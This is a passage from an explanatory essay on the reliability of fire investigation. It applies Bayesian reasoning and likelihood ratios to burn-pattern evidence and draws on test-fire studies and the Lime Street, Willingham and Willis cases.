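A more serious problem is that the records contain investigators' verdicts, many of them based on the indicators in question. If somebody poured and lit a liquid in 50 of 1,000 fully involved rooms, then on the figures above, 45 of those 50 floors will show the mark, and so will 760 of the other 950. Investigators who treat the mark as proof will record 805 arsons, a rate of about 80 percent when the true rate is 5 percent. Anyone who takes a prior from the records will therefore start with the inflated rate.

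A likelihood ratio calculated from the files would also be wrong. In this example, every recorded arson has the mark and no recorded accident does, so a researcher who checked the indicator against past verdicts would find no errors.

If bad indicators inflated the real records, recorded arson should have fallen as investigators stopped using them, and it did. *In Shadow of Willingham Case Old Arson Cases Questionned With New Science* (Nicas, 2010) reports that Massachusetts investigators ruled 2,133 of roughly 10,600 structure fires arson in 1984, but only 618 of about 10,200 in 2001. Texas Observer's *Willingham’s Not the Only One* reports that arsons in Texas fell from nearly 16,000 in 1997 to just under 6,000 in 2007, while the total number of fires stayed fairly constant.

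But a fall in recorded arson can have several causes too. Stephen Coan, the Massachusetts fire marshal, credited fire education, visible policing and successful prosecutions. Lentini told Nicas that he knew no explanation for so dramatic a decline except that many accidents had once been mistaken for arson. Two years later, in *The Evolution of Fire Investigation and Its Impact on Arson Cases*, Lentini (2012) was more moderate. He called it "a little extreme" to attribute the whole change to either fewer mistakes or better prevention, and noted that the national reporting forms had dropped the category "incendiary or suspicious", which by itself would lower the count. National counts had also been falling steeply in the 1980s, before NFPA 921 existed.

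The Massachusetts comparison is the most useful of these because it ends in 2001, before a change in the state's reporting methods. Even so, it cannot distinguish fewer arsons from fewer mistaken findings of arson.

The records may also miss real arsons. A US Justice Department guide, *Fire and Arson Scene Investigation*, called the 1997 figure of almost 16 percent of all reported fires "probably very conservative", because investigators treat a fire as accidental until they can prove otherwise and some communities are reluctant to report arson. Without an independent way to check old verdicts, nobody knows how large either error is. An investigator can still try a range of priors, as in the table above, and check whether the conclusion holds for all of them.

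### The prosecutor's fallacy

Thompson and Schumann used the name "prosecutor's fallacy" for an argument one of them heard from an experienced deputy district attorney. Suppose the defendant and the perpetrator share a blood type found in 10 percent of the population. The prosecutor reasoned that an innocent defendant would have a 10 percent chance of matching, so this defendant must be 90 percent likely to be guilty. He confused the probability that an innocent defendant would match with the probability that a matching defendant is innocent.

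Suppose that every lawyer owns a briefcase, and so does one person in ten in the general population. Most briefcase owners are probably not lawyers, because lawyers are so rare. The prosecutor's mistaken reasoning would make a man with a briefcase 90 percent likely to be a lawyer. For the blood type, a prior of 20 percent should rise to 71 percent, not 90.

Subtracting from 100 percent gives nearly the right answer when the prior is 50 percent, the match is rare, and a guilty person would almost certainly match. That is why 1 percent led to 99 percent in the floor example. With a prior of 5 percent, the same evidence leads to 83 percent.

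Thompson and Schumann tested 144 students on a written case about a liquor store robbery. The suspect's hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the robber's ski mask, and 2 percent of people would match. Half the students read that there was "only a two percent chance" of a match if the suspect were innocent. The other half read that 2 percent of people have such hair, or about 20,000 in a city of a million.

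In the first group, 16 of 72 students put the probability of guilt at exactly 98 percent, compared with 3 of 72 in the second. Some of the 16 may have reasoned correctly, because a student who began at 50 percent should finish at 98. But the researchers assigned students to the two versions at random, so differences in starting point are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The second version encouraged the opposite mistake. Twelve students in that group, compared with six in the first, did not change their estimate at all after reading about the hair. Thompson and Schumann call this the defense attorney's fallacy, the belief that a matching trait is no evidence of guilt if thousands of people share it. The reasoning fails because almost none of those thousands were suspects, and a match that only 2 percent of innocent people would show multiplies the odds of guilt by about 50.

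### What an expert should report

The posterior depends on the prior, which may depend on motive, witnesses and other matters outside the expert's field. Many forensic scientists conclude that an expert should report how probable the findings are under each hypothesis and leave the probability of guilt to the court. For example, the expert might testify that a floor mark is about as probable after an accidental fire that filled the room as after a fire with poured petrol.

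*Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* lists the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes among the bodies that recommend this approach. It also criticises the common practice of reporting a "probable identification", because that phrase describes a posterior probability. The ISO (2025) standard on interpreting forensic findings covers every forensic discipline and extends to interpretation at a scene. It applies whether an opinion rests on human judgement or on a statistical model. *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting*, a statement from a European professional society, describes the standard's method as the likelihood-ratio framework, based on Bayes' theorem.

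The rule is awkward for fire investigators, who usually have to classify a fire's cause. An investigator who calls a fire incendiary is stating a posterior probability, and a jury cannot tell how much of it came from the burn patterns on the floor and how much from the investigator's opinion of the defendant. Investigators can reduce this problem by reporting separately what each trace contributes.

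### Networks for fire evidence

At a fire scene, several uncertain steps usually separate a suspected cause from a trace. A Bayesian network represents these steps as a graph with arrows, like the graphs for the wet pavement. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. When someone enters an observation, a computer applies Bayes' rule across the whole graph.

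Biedermann, Semadeni and colleagues (2005), in *The evaluation of evidence in the forensic investigation of fire incidents*, built such a network for traces of a flammable liquid detected in fire debris. They chose networks because the evidence after a fire is often incomplete or vague. In the second part, also from 2005, they built networks for two examples from casework and reported that the networks were a great help in evaluating evidence coherently. A coherent evaluation can still be wrong, though, if the figures in the network's tables are wrong.

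A small network with made-up figures illustrates the benefit. Suppose a pour leaves petrol residue in the debris 70 percent of the time, and petrol from innocent sources leaves residue in 10 percent of living rooms. The laboratory reports petrol in 95 percent of samples that contain it and 2 percent of samples that do not. The probability of a positive report is then about 0.70 if somebody poured petrol and 0.11 if nobody did, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 6.

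If the fire is in a garage instead, where innocent petrol leaves residue 60 percent of the time, the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.58, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. The laboratory's work is equally good in both cases, and its report would be the same. To use the network, the investigator has to estimate how often innocent petrol leaves residue, which is easy to forget when the report states only that the sample contained petrol.

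### Reverse inference in brain imaging

Fire investigators have had few counts to put into such tables, but neuroscientists have large databases. In 2006, Poldrack used one in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* to measure the strength of a popular inference from brain activity back to a cognitive process.

In a typical brain imaging experiment, people perform a task that involves a known mental process, and a scanner shows which parts of the brain become more active. Poldrack described an "epidemic" of researchers reasoning the other way, from activity in a region to the mental process behind it, which he called reverse inference. In one study, for example, researchers found more activity in the striatum of rats when pups suckled than when the rats received cocaine. Other studies had linked the striatum to reward, so the researchers concluded that suckling was more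 rewarding than cocaine. Poldrack said this reasoning commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, but thought it could still provide some evidence.

To find out how much, Poldrack took Broca's area, a region towards the front of the left side of the brain known for its role in language. The BrainMap database then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and he counted how many of those comparisons reported activity inside a cube 20 millimetres wide in that region.

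| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share with activity | 19% | 8.5% |

The likelihood ratio is 19 / 8.5, or about 2.3, which is weak evidence by a common convention. Activity in the region would raise a prior probability of 50 percent to 69 percent. The prior is often lower than 50 percent, because researchers tend to use reverse inference when the task was not designed to engage the process. The same activity would raise a prior of 20 percent to only 36 percent.

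Of the 365 comparisons that showed activity, 166, or 45 percent, concerned language. That percentage depends partly on how often neuroscientists chose to study language, so it shouldn't be read as the probability of language given activity. If they had run twice as many language experiments with similar results, the percentage would have risen even though brains worked the same way. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because it divides the rate of activity among language comparisons by the rate among the others.

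Poldrack found that a more precise trace was better evidence. A cube 4 millimetres wide gave a ratio of 4.5, compared with 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. He also warned that the database sorted experiments into broad categories that probably do not match the mind's actual processes. For example, if some of the "other" tasks involved silent speech, the region would look less specific to language than it is. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, a later study, likewise notes that some brain structures are active in many tasks, so activity there is weak evidence of which function is at work.

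### When nobody has the frequencies

Courts and fire investigators rarely have counts like these. No register records how often accidental house fires leave a particular mark, and a made-up number may impress a jury more than it should. Forensic bodies disagree about what to do when such data are missing. According to *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, the European network's guideline requires the expert to assign a number, and allows no assessment if the expert cannot assign a likelihood ratio. The UK regulator's code allows an assessment in words in appropriate circumstances.

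An investigator who gives an opinion in words rather than numbers is still assuming something about frequencies. Suppose an investigator testifies that a mark makes a pour practically certain. If a pour was as likely as not before the mark was considered, and nine pours in ten leave such a mark, then the mark alone can raise the probability to 99 percent only if no more than about one in 110 fires without a pour leaves it too. An investigator who has no idea whether that is true has no basis for the testimony. Carpenter and colleagues wrote that the knowledge needed to tell the two kinds of floor apart after flashover "exists only in the imagination of certain fire investigators".

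Words can also obscure how strong the evidence is. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* examined the phrases that examiners chose when comparing photographs of faces. For one pair, most examiners reported "strong support" for both showing the same person, although the calculated likelihood ratio was about 27. The European scale uses that phrase for ratios between 10,000 and a million. If the prior probability that the photographs show the same person is one in 1,000, a ratio of 27 raises it to less than 3 percent, while a ratio of 10,000 raises it to 91 percent.

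This reply shows that leaving a number unstated is no safer than stating it, but stating a guess does not make it a measurement. Taroni and Biedermann (2015), in *Uncertainty in forensic science*, argue that experts should openly acknowledge the unavoidable uncertainty in their work rather than claim certainty. A fire investigator could give a range for the unknown rate, explain where it came from, and say so if the range is too wide to favour either side.

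Researchers can sometimes produce the missing data. Sigman and Williams (2016), in *Assessing Evidentiary Value in Fire Debris Analysis*, calculated likelihood ratios for chemical residues using computer-mixed data from ignitable liquids and from materials that break down in heat. Those ratios help assess whether residue is present, but not how it got there.

It would take about 300 test burns without liquid, none leaving a floor mark, to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of such fires leave one. Five burns could be enough to refute that claim if two or more left marks, because at a true rate of 1 percent that would happen only about once in a thousand sets of five.

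## What test fires show about floor patterns and origins

Investigators use burn patterns to judge whether somebody poured a liquid on the floor and where in the building the fire began. Test fires make it possible to check both judgments, because the people who light the fires know what happened.

### Lime Street

On the night of 15 October 1990, a house fire on Lime Street in Jacksonville, Florida, killed two women, one of them pregnant, and four children. Gerald Lewis, the estranged husband of one of the women, escaped with his three-year-old son. According to Folio Weekly's *Nightmare On Lime Street* (2010), Lewis told police he had been asleep in a car beside the house and woke to see flames through the living-room window. He said he ran in, found a single sofa cushion burning, and threw a pot of water on it. He tried to follow the women upstairs, but the smoke was too thick, so he picked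 up his son and ran out. As he stepped off the porch he heard a "whoosh", and the whole house was on fire. He thought three to five minutes had passed since he left the car.

The police had reasons to doubt Lewis. His wife had a restraining order against him, he had once threatened to burn down her house, and their divorce hearing was three days away. A bleach bottle partly full of petrol lay in the car. Inside the house, investigators found pour patterns in the hallway and blistered char on the floorboards. The window glass lacked the smoke stains they expected from a slow fire, and they believed a burning sofa would only smoulder. They concluded that Lewis had carried his son out, poured petrol through the living room, hallway and porch as he left, and lit it from outside. *Testimony Tested by Fire* (Powell, 1992) counts five points the investigators thought could prove arson. Prosecutors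 charged Lewis with six counts of first-degree murder and planned to seek the death penalty.

Lewis's public defender, Pat McGuinness, had learned from an earlier arson case to search a fire scene quickly, and he called in two investigators to dig through the rubble. They found melted pots and pans in the hallway, bits of garden hose under the porch and a kitchen tap that had melted in the "on" position. These finds are easier to explain if people in the house had time to fight a small fire with water. Lewis said he had the bottle of petrol because he had mowed his wife's lawn, and the petrol matched what was in the mower. That explained the bottle but did not rule out that some of the petrol had gone on the floor. Wood samples from the house contained no trace of accelerant. The state had reported accelerant on Lewis's clothes and shoes, but a second test contradicted this.

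The prosecutors still thought Lewis was guilty, and decided to run an experiment to support their theory. They hired Lentini, who had read the reports and expected to help send Lewis to the electric chair, and brought in John DeHaan, an arson expert at the California Department of Justice. DeHaan noticed that the condemned house next door was nearly identical to the one that had burned. Jail inmates fitted it with new wallboard, windows and carpet. The company that had rented out the original sofa no longer carried it, so the prosecutors found a family with the same model and bought theirs. They also put bags of clothes in the hallway, as there had been on the night of the fire.

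In March 1991 a firefighter touched a small flame to the sofa. The team expected the fire to smoulder and go out. Instead, the room reached flashover in about four minutes. Lentini told Life of the Law, a radio programme, that he had expected it to take at least 10 to 15. Flames ran out of the living room and up the stairs, and a microphone picked up a firefighter saying, "We may have just proved the defendant's case." Lentini later found the same kind of trail marks in the wood that investigators regarded as proof of arson.

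The team then repaired and refurnished the house, poured as much petrol on the floors as was missing from the bleach bottle, and had a firefighter light it from outside. This fire took about a minute longer than the sofa fire to engulf the living room. One fire of each kind is too few to show that petrol is slower, especially since the house had already burned once before the second test. But the speed of the original fire had been part of the case against Lewis, and the first test showed that a fire in an ordinary sofa could spread as quickly.

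Lentini told the prosecutor that he could not give the deposition planned for the next day, and the state dropped all charges that month. DeHaan (1992), in *Fire*, concluded that the damage was too extensive to establish either petrol or a sofa fire as the cause. He found that lighting the sofa reproduced many of the original observations, but that the fire's timing and sequence did not match what Lewis had said. He also thought that petrol in the living room and hallway would have trapped the people upstairs almost at once, whereas a sofa fire would have left them some time to escape. Some later accounts make the result sound more definite than it was. WNIJ and WNIU (2011), two public radio stations that carried an interview with Lentini, reported that the investigation had determined that the fire was not arson.

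The experiment undermined the floor evidence but did not solve the case. The marks appeared in the first burn even though nobody had poured anything, so poured liquid is not the only thing that leaves them. Lentini said on WNIJ and WNIU that investigators came to believe it was because they would see a mark, find petrol, and connect the two. The next time they saw such a mark, they would assume that petrol had caused it. They could have noticed the mistake only by looking for petrol and treating its absence as evidence. At Lime Street the laboratory had found no petrol in the wood, but the prosecutors kept to their theory until they watched the sofa burn.

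### Floor marks with and without liquid

Two larger sets of test burns followed, both reported in 1997. The US Fire Administration paid for the first, which began in November 1994. Hopkins and Gorbett, in *Fire Pattern Persistence and Predictability on Interior Finish and Construction Materials*, quote the summary of those tests, which endorsed many of the ideas about pattern analysis in the 1995 edition of NFPA 921. Since its first edition, that guide had treated holes burned through floors as a common result of flashover, so the summary was not endorsing the old indicators.

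Putorti carried out the second set of test fires for the National Institute of Justice. Rooms he lit by the same method differed in how badly they burned and in the location and type of their burn patterns. He thought ventilation was the likely reason and recommended controlling it tightly in future experiments. If the same ignition method can leave such different patterns, a trainee who watches one demonstration fire does not learn even what that method usually does.

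In *Fire Pattern Analysis and Case Study Review in Post-Flashover Fires*, Bieber, a defence investigator who founded the Arson Research Project, directly compared floors burned with and without liquid accelerant. In October 2011, the project burned four furnished rooms in Palo Alto, California, each 12 feet (3.7 metres) square. The team poured about 90 ounces (2.7 litres) of paint thinner in the middle of one room and used no liquid accelerant in the other three. All four rooms burned for up to two and a half minutes after flashover.

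All four floors had irregular marks and deep charring, and all four rooms had the blistered char that investigators once associated with accelerants. Two rooms had vinyl tiles, which shrank and curled both in the room with paint thinner and in the room without it. Peak temperatures were almost the same in every room, above 1,700 °F (about 930 °C). The room with paint thinner heated up fastest, but at Lime Street the petrol fire had been the slower of the two.

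The next month, 33 fire investigators at a training conference examined twelve pieces of floor from these rooms, along with photographs and diagrams. Four of the marks had formed where there was liquid, and the other eight where there was none. For each piece, the investigators could answer that there had been liquid, that there had been none, or that they could not tell from the mark. A third of all answers were that they could not tell, and 49.9 percent of the rest were correct.

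Bieber concluded that judging these marks by eye is no more reliable than tossing a coin. In fact an investigator who always answered "no liquid" would have done better than a coin, with 67 percent correct. The overall percentage also combines two rates that matter separately. Let h be the share of definite answers that were "liquid" when there had been liquid, and f the share that were "liquid" when there had been none. If the definite answers were spread evenly over the twelve pieces, an accuracy of one half means that

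(4h + 8(1 − f)) / 12 = ½, and therefore h = 2f − ½.

The likelihood ratio for an answer of "liquid" is h/f, which equals 2 − 1/(2f). Since h is at most 1, f is at most 0.75 and the ratio is at most 1.33. Even if the errors were distributed in the way most favourable to the investigators, an answer of "liquid" should raise a prior of 50 percent to only 57 percent.

The study's main weakness is its small number of fires. The investigators gave 396 answers about only twelve pieces of floor, and only one of the four rooms had contained liquid. A different liquid or floor might leave a mark that investigators could recognise. Bieber's claim that "there is simply nothing to differentiate" the two kinds of mark therefore goes beyond the results. But a court that hears an expert identify a pour by eye needs some evidence that experts can do this after flashover, and the 33 investigators in this study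 could not.

More recent test fires in houses have charred large areas of floor from a small starting flame. *Impact of Fixed Ventilation on Fire Damage Patterns in Full-Scale Structures* (Madrzykowski and Weinschenk, 2019) describes 21 fires in two full-sized houses built inside a laboratory. In two of them, a sofa fire in the living room burned for about seven minutes after flashover with the front door open. The carpet and its padding burned away, except under solid objects such as the base of a lamp, and the wooden floor beneath charred from the wall where the fire began to the front door. The Lime Street investigators had expected a man pouring petrol on his way out to leave that kind of path.

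The 2011 edition of NFPA 921, which Bieber quotes, says investigators should not attribute a curved or pool-shaped floor mark to an ignitable liquid based on appearance alone. A laboratory should confirm that the liquid was present. The guide also advises against the term "pour pattern" and recommends "irregularly shaped fire pattern", which doesn't name a cause.

Lentini warns that when a laboratory finds a medium petroleum distillate, a class that includes many paint thinners, in a sample from a hardwood floor, the result means little unless a comparison sample from elsewhere tests negative. Solvents in floor coatings can stay in the wood for a long time.

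Some investigators continued to see pour patterns where there were none. In *Fire Investigation Origin Determination Survey*, Gorbett and Tinsley showed nearly 600 investigators a photograph of fire damage and asked which effects they could identify. The photograph contained no pour pattern, but 74 of them, about 13 percent, reported one. Twice as many reported shiny char, another of the old indicators, which was also absent.

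### Where the fire began

Patterns that can't show whether somebody used petrol might still help investigators find where the fire started. The first place to catch fire has usually burned the longest, so it seems reasonable to look for the lowest and deepest charring. In 2005, instructors from ATF, the US federal agency that investigates arson and explosions, tested how well investigators could locate a fire's origin from its burn patterns.

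Carman's *Improving the Understanding of Post-Flashover Fire Behavior* describes the exercise. The instructors used two nearly identical rooms, each 12 by 14 feet (3.7 by 4.3 metres), with the same furniture and one open doorway each. They lit crumpled newspaper in a different place in each room, let the fires burn past flashover, and put them out. Then 53 investigators who had not seen the fires looked briefly at both rooms, without moving any debris, and wrote down which quarter of each room they thought the fire had started in.

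Three of the 53 investigators were right about the first room and three about the second, but none was right about both. Random guessing would give about 13 correct answers per room on average, and three or fewer only about once in 4,000 tries. The patterns therefore misled the investigators, drawing most of them to the wrong part of the room.

It is unclear exactly how long the rooms burned. The abstract gives seven minutes for each. The investigators were told that the fires reached flashover in about 210 seconds and burned for another 120, a total of five and a half minutes, but a later passage gives 210 seconds for each stage. The rooms therefore burned for either two or three and a half minutes after flashover.

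In both rooms, the wall opposite the doorway was badly damaged because air from the door flowed across the room and fed the flames there. Investigators who took the worst damage for the origin mistook an effect of this airflow for evidence of where the fire began. Carman later simulated the first fire on a computer and found that, by the end, a point on that wall had received at least as much heat as a point near the origin, even though the wall had started heating later.

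The first fire began beside the bed, near a rear corner. Little fresh air reached that corner after flashover, and a patch of wall that the early flames had burned clean of soot remained visible. The second fire began in front of the bed, about three feet from the door, and later burning obscured whatever marks it had left. ATF's investigators could not identify the second fire's origin from the patterns, even though they knew where it was.

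Carman acknowledges that these conditions were harder than those of a real investigation, in which people can clear debris, question witnesses and return to the scene. The exercise measured how well investigators could find the origin from a quick look at the patterns. ATF instructors recall similar results from a course in Georgia for experienced investigators. They say that fewer than 10 percent of each class since the early 1990s had found the origin of a fire in a small set of rooms, but they kept no written records.

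Investigators did much better in Gorbett and Tinsley's online survey, which used a fire at Eastern Kentucky University. The researchers lit a small pool of heptane, a flammable liquid, under an end table and later photographed every wall and piece of furniture. They divided a plan of the room into small squares and asked participants to choose the one that best matched the origin. Participants could then change their answers after seeing measurements of how deeply the furniture had charred and how far heat had damaged the wallboard. About 8,000 people could have taken part, and 586 gave complete responses.

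| What the investigator mainly relied on | Responses | Right from photographs | Right with measurements as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire effects, such as melting and charring | 314 | 79% | 82% |
| Fire patterns, the shapes that effects form | 224 | 66% | 71% |
| Arrows drawn to show how heat and flame moved | 48 | 77% | 79% |
| All investigators | 586 | 74% | 78% |

These figures count either of two squares as correct. If only the more popular square counts, accuracy falls to 50 percent with the photographs alone and 58 percent with the measurements. Both results are far better than chance, since the plan had at least 27 squares. The benefit of the measurements is less certain, because everyone saw the photographs first and some people may have improved just by taking a second look.

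The measurements increased confidence more than accuracy. The share of investigators who said they were 100 percent confident rose from 18 to 28 percent, while the share who were right rose by four percentage points. About 77 percent had said that nobody can accurately determine an origin from photographs alone, yet when they had to do so, three quarters said they were at least 75 percent confident in their answers.

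Burning time may explain part of the difference between this survey and the ATF exercise, since the Kentucky fire burned for only about 80 seconds after flashover. But the two studies also differed in their rooms, openings, kinds of evidence and participants. Those in the survey were volunteers and perhaps unusually keen. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to burn matching rooms for different periods after flashover and show them to comparable groups of investigators.

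Lentini told Life of the Law that once a fire has burned for three minutes past flashover, it is almost impossible to tell where in the room it started. In 2020 Lentini wrote more broadly that attempts to validate origin determination had so far failed. The survey is evidence against the broader claim, at least for a fire that went out soon after flashover. But it tested only one fire, and even for that fire about a quarter of the investigators chose the wrong place.

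### Whether early patterns survive flashover

Investigators can find an origin from patterns after a long fire only if later burning doesn't always destroy the first marks. Hopkins and Gorbett, working with the fire investigator Patrick Kennedy, argue that the first marks survive. They burned eight furnished rooms in Kentucky in 2005 and 2006, in pairs made as alike as possible. Seven of the rooms became fully involved and burned for another two to six minutes. Dangerous weather forced the team to put out the other fire before it involved the whole room, which gave them a useful record of the patterns at an earlier stage.

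After comparing that room with the others, they concluded that marks from the first plume of hot gas were still on the walls after full involvement, though their edges were less distinct. Each sofa fire left almost the same outline on the wall behind the sofa. Gorbett, Hicks and colleagues, in *Full-Scale Room Burn Pattern Study*, had already found close similarities between matching rooms in the first six burns, including in the depth to which heat had driven water out of the wallboard, which they measured with a gauge. Putorti had found little consistency, but the Kentucky team controlled ventilation as far as possible, as he had recommended.

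Carman objected that Hopkins and Gorbett had wrongly assumed that the walls, ceiling and floor all receive almost the same heat after flashover, overlooking the uneven supply of oxygen. They also gave few details about ventilation, such as when windows broke, although they thought that ventilation accounted for most of the variation between fires. Carman accepted that early marks had survived in these rooms, but worried that readers would expect them to survive everywhere.

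The Kentucky burns also do not show what marks a fire starting elsewhere in the same room would have left. Hopkins and Gorbett planned to move the origin in future research. The ATF instructors had already varied the origin between two rooms, and both ended up with similar damage opposite the door.

Another problem is that the researchers knew where each fire had started when they identified the surviving marks. Students who had not watched the fires examined the rooms and looked for the origins, but the paper does not report how many succeeded. The burns therefore show that an origin can leave a lasting mark, but not that investigators can tell it apart from the other marks in the room.

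One of Carman's own rooms kept its early mark and the other did not, so the two sides disagree mainly about how common each result is. Madrzykowski and Weinschenk looked for the conditions that produce each one. They set 13 fires in a single-storey house of 111 square metres and eight in a two-storey house of 297 square metres, changing which doors and windows were open. They tested most arrangements in the smaller house twice to see whether the damage would be repeated.

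With every outside door and window closed, the living-room fires flashed over, used up the oxygen and went out in less than five minutes. The damage to the furniture still showed which direction the fire had come from. With the front door open, the furniture burned down to its charred frames, which no longer showed the fire's direction. Five minutes after ignition, the only flames left were near the door, because the gas near the sofa where the fire started had too little oxygen to burn.

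The wall behind that sofa kept marks that framed the point of origin because the flames had moved away, even though the room burned for about seven minutes after flashover. Lentini considers finding the origin almost impossible after less than half that time. In the second ATF room, where the origin was close to the door, three and a half minutes at most had been enough to hide it. Whether the origin can still be identified therefore depends on whether it continues to receive air, as well as on how long the room burns.

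The open door produced misleading marks as well. A television stand beside it caught fire late and left a clean-burned patch on the wall, with a dark plume mark up one side. An investigator could easily mistake these marks for the place where the fire started, or for evidence of a second fire set separately.

Across all 21 fires, Madrzykowski and Weinschenk found that early patterns survived if the openings were far from the origin. Near open doors and windows, the early patterns had disappeared or were hard to distinguish from later damage. Fires with the same openings left similar damage, so an investigator who knows which doors and windows were open has some basis for predicting how air moved through the fire. They also report that patterns in the room of origin indicated the correct area of origin once they took ventilation into account. However, they already knew where each fire had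 started, and they had designed the experiments to compare damage with measurements, not to test whether investigators could find an unknown origin.

FSRI followed these house fires with its oxygen-measuring project. Its researchers and ATF's fire laboratory tested ten arrangements of fuel, openings and wall linings in single rooms and a pair of connected rooms. In several tests they installed a wooden floor and put the fire out two minutes after flashover. They then cut a section of the floor into pieces, which they dried and weighed to measure how much wood had burned at each point.

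Such a map could help with floor marks as well as origins, because it would show how unevenly a floor burns in a fire with a known supply of air. The institute plans to publish the findings in journals, but its project description contains no results. The rooms are simpler than most homes, with a symmetrical layout and openings that stay the same during the fire. In a real fire, windows break, people leave doors open as they escape, and firefighters make new openings, all of which can change where the flames spread and where the damage occurs.

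### Which patterns are still informative

Investigators can allow for ventilation by asking what damage they would expect regardless of where the fire started. The most conspicuous damage in the ATF rooms was a badly burned wall opposite the door. This damage was about equally likely whether the fire began by the door or in the corner, so its likelihood ratio for those two origins was close to 1. A clean-burned patch in the rear corner was much better evidence of where the fire started. Little air reached that corner after flashover, so an early fire there was the most plausible explanation.

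Each room also had a chair in the rear corner, and the chair in the first room burned much more severely. The later burning did similar damage to that corner in both rooms, so Carman attributed most of the difference to the fire that had started near the first chair. Investigators of real fires do not have a second room for comparison. They have to use the position of the openings, a computer model or test fires in similar rooms to estimate the damage that air alone would have caused. The estimate will be poor if they do not know when a window broke or whether a door was open.

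Patterns are most useful if the fire went out before flashover or soon after it, or if it started well away from any opening. If the room burned for several minutes and the fire may have started near an open door, an investigator may have to report the whole room as the area of origin unless there is other evidence, such as a witness or a video. For floor marks, whether the room reached flashover matters more than where the openings were. An isolated burn has fewer possible explanations in a room that never reached flashover, although melted foam or a fallen curtain could still have caused it. After flashover, an investigator who suspects a liquid should send samples to a laboratory and not rely on the shape of the mark.

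Training may help investigators find origins more accurately. By the time of his paper, Carman had taught about 1,000 investigators to picture how air moves through a burning room. He reports that their feedback was overwhelmingly positive and that many felt confident applying what they had learned, but he gives no figures on whether their accuracy improved. Confidence rose faster than accuracy in the Kentucky survey, so a better test of the training would be to repeat the 2005 exercise with investigators who have taken the course and others who have not.

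## The Willingham and Willis cases

Ernest Willis and Cameron Todd Willingham each survived a house fire in Texas that killed other people. Both said they woke to find the house burning. In both cases, investigators concluded from the burn marks that somebody had poured a liquid on the floor and lit it, and juries sentenced both men to death. Texas executed Willingham in February 2004 and freed Willis that October.

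The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint No. 09.01* (2011) contains the most detailed account of the two investigations. The commission is a state body that reviews complaints about forensic work. Its report includes a 2009 review by the fire scientist Craig Beyler, which the commission ordered.

### Two fires

In June 1986 Willis and his cousin Billy were guests at a house in Iraan, Texas. Police had arrested the tenants after neighbours complained about noise, leaving the cousins there with two women, Gail Jo Allison and Elizabeth Belue. The fire department got the call at 4.44 a.m. Willis said he had been asleep on the living-room couch, woke to smoke, ran through the fire to a back bedroom to rouse one of the women, and ran out again when the smoke overcame him. Billy escaped through a window. Both women died. A deputy sheriff found the cousins' answers suspicious.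 After Willis failed a polygraph test, the deputy hired a crew to empty the house so investigators could look at the floors.

Willingham's house in Corsicana burned on the morning of 23 December 1991, while his wife was out. Willingham said his daughter Amber's cries woke him and he told her to get out. He crawled into the children's bedroom to look for her twin sisters. He saw an orange glow high in the room but could not find the twins in the smoke. He left by the front door after something burning fell on his shoulder. He broke the bedroom windows from the porch, and flames came out. All three girls died. Police handcuffed Willingham for his own safety because he kept trying to go back inside.

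At Willis's trial in 1987, the fire witnesses were Edward Cheever, a deputy state fire marshal who had held his certificate for eight months when the house burned, and John Dailey, an insurance investigator. At Willingham's trial in 1992, they were Manuel Vasquez, a deputy fire marshal, and Douglas Fogg, Corsicana's assistant fire chief. Cheever also helped examine the Willingham house.

| Trace | Reading in the Willis case | Reading in the Willingham case |
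|---|---|---|
| Irregular marks on the floor | A flammable liquid ran across the floor and burned | Somebody poured a liquid, which formed puddles |
| Burning close to the floor | The source of heat was low, as with liquid on the floor | The lowest burning marked a place where the fire began |
| Charring beneath the front doorway | Liquid ran under the door frame | Liquid ran under the metal threshold |
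| Burning beneath furniture | Liquid flowed under the couch or dripped through it | A fire had burned under the bed, a sign of arson |
| The survivor's lack of serious burns | Anyone who ran through such a fire would have burns | Only the person who lit the hallway could have escaped through it |

The Willis house had thin wood panelling on most of its walls and combustible tiles on its ceilings, so a fast, destructive fire was to be expected. The state's written report described both surfaces as sheetrock (gypsum board). Dailey noticed the panelling and knew it burned quickly, but he told the jury that nothing in the front rooms could account for such severe damage without an added liquid.

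Nobody established what the liquid was. Dailey's report suggested methanol from four one-quart bottles that a tenant said he had left on the porch, but the bottles in the case photographs had held the insecticide malathion. According to figures Beyler cites from spill experiments, four quarts (one US gallon, or 3.8 litres) would cover about 57 square feet (5.3 square metres) of hard floor but only 6 to 12 square feet of carpet. Splashing would spread the liquid further, but Dailey believed somebody had poured large amounts through three rooms, two of them carpeted.

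Dailey sent ten samples to a laboratory, which found no ignitable liquid in any of them. This is weaker evidence against a pour than it seems, because workers had already thrown out the carpet from the two worst-burnt rooms and washed the floors. Dailey did not sample the discarded carpet because pieces from both rooms were mixed in one pile.

### The Willingham testimony, mark by mark

Vasquez compared the marks on Willingham's floor to spilled milk and spilled Coke. "Liquid creates puddles," he told the jury, and he concluded that somebody must have poured something. Fogg called the marks "very clear" signs of accelerants. But the entire children's bedroom and the front of the hallway had been on fire, and test burns have since produced similar marks without any liquid in rooms that burned this way. The bedroom also contained a plastic slide, a toy kitchen and a patch of carpet, all of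 which could have melted onto the floor and burned there. Fogg maintained that the toys had not melted, which Beyler found incredible. Under cross-examination, Fogg conceded that puddle shapes can have other causes, and Vasquez said the same of deep burns in a floor.

Vasquez spoke of "the total saturation of this floor". Beyler estimated that covering the hard floor of an ordinary room takes two to four gallons (8 to 15 litres), which he considered more than an arsonist would usually have. Such a pour would also add little to the heat of the fire. At the typical fuel load he gives, a 150-square-foot room holds about 750 pounds of combustible material, while enough liquid to cover its floor weighs about 16 pounds. Arsonists use petrol because it lights easily and spreads flame fast, but most of the later damage would come from the furniture and the room burning.

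Vasquez also took charring at the bottom of a wall as evidence that a fire had started there, because "All fire goes up." After flashover, low burning shows only that the whole room was alight. He made a similar inference from a V-shaped mark in the hallway. Such a mark shows that something burned at its base at some point during the fire, not necessarily at the start.

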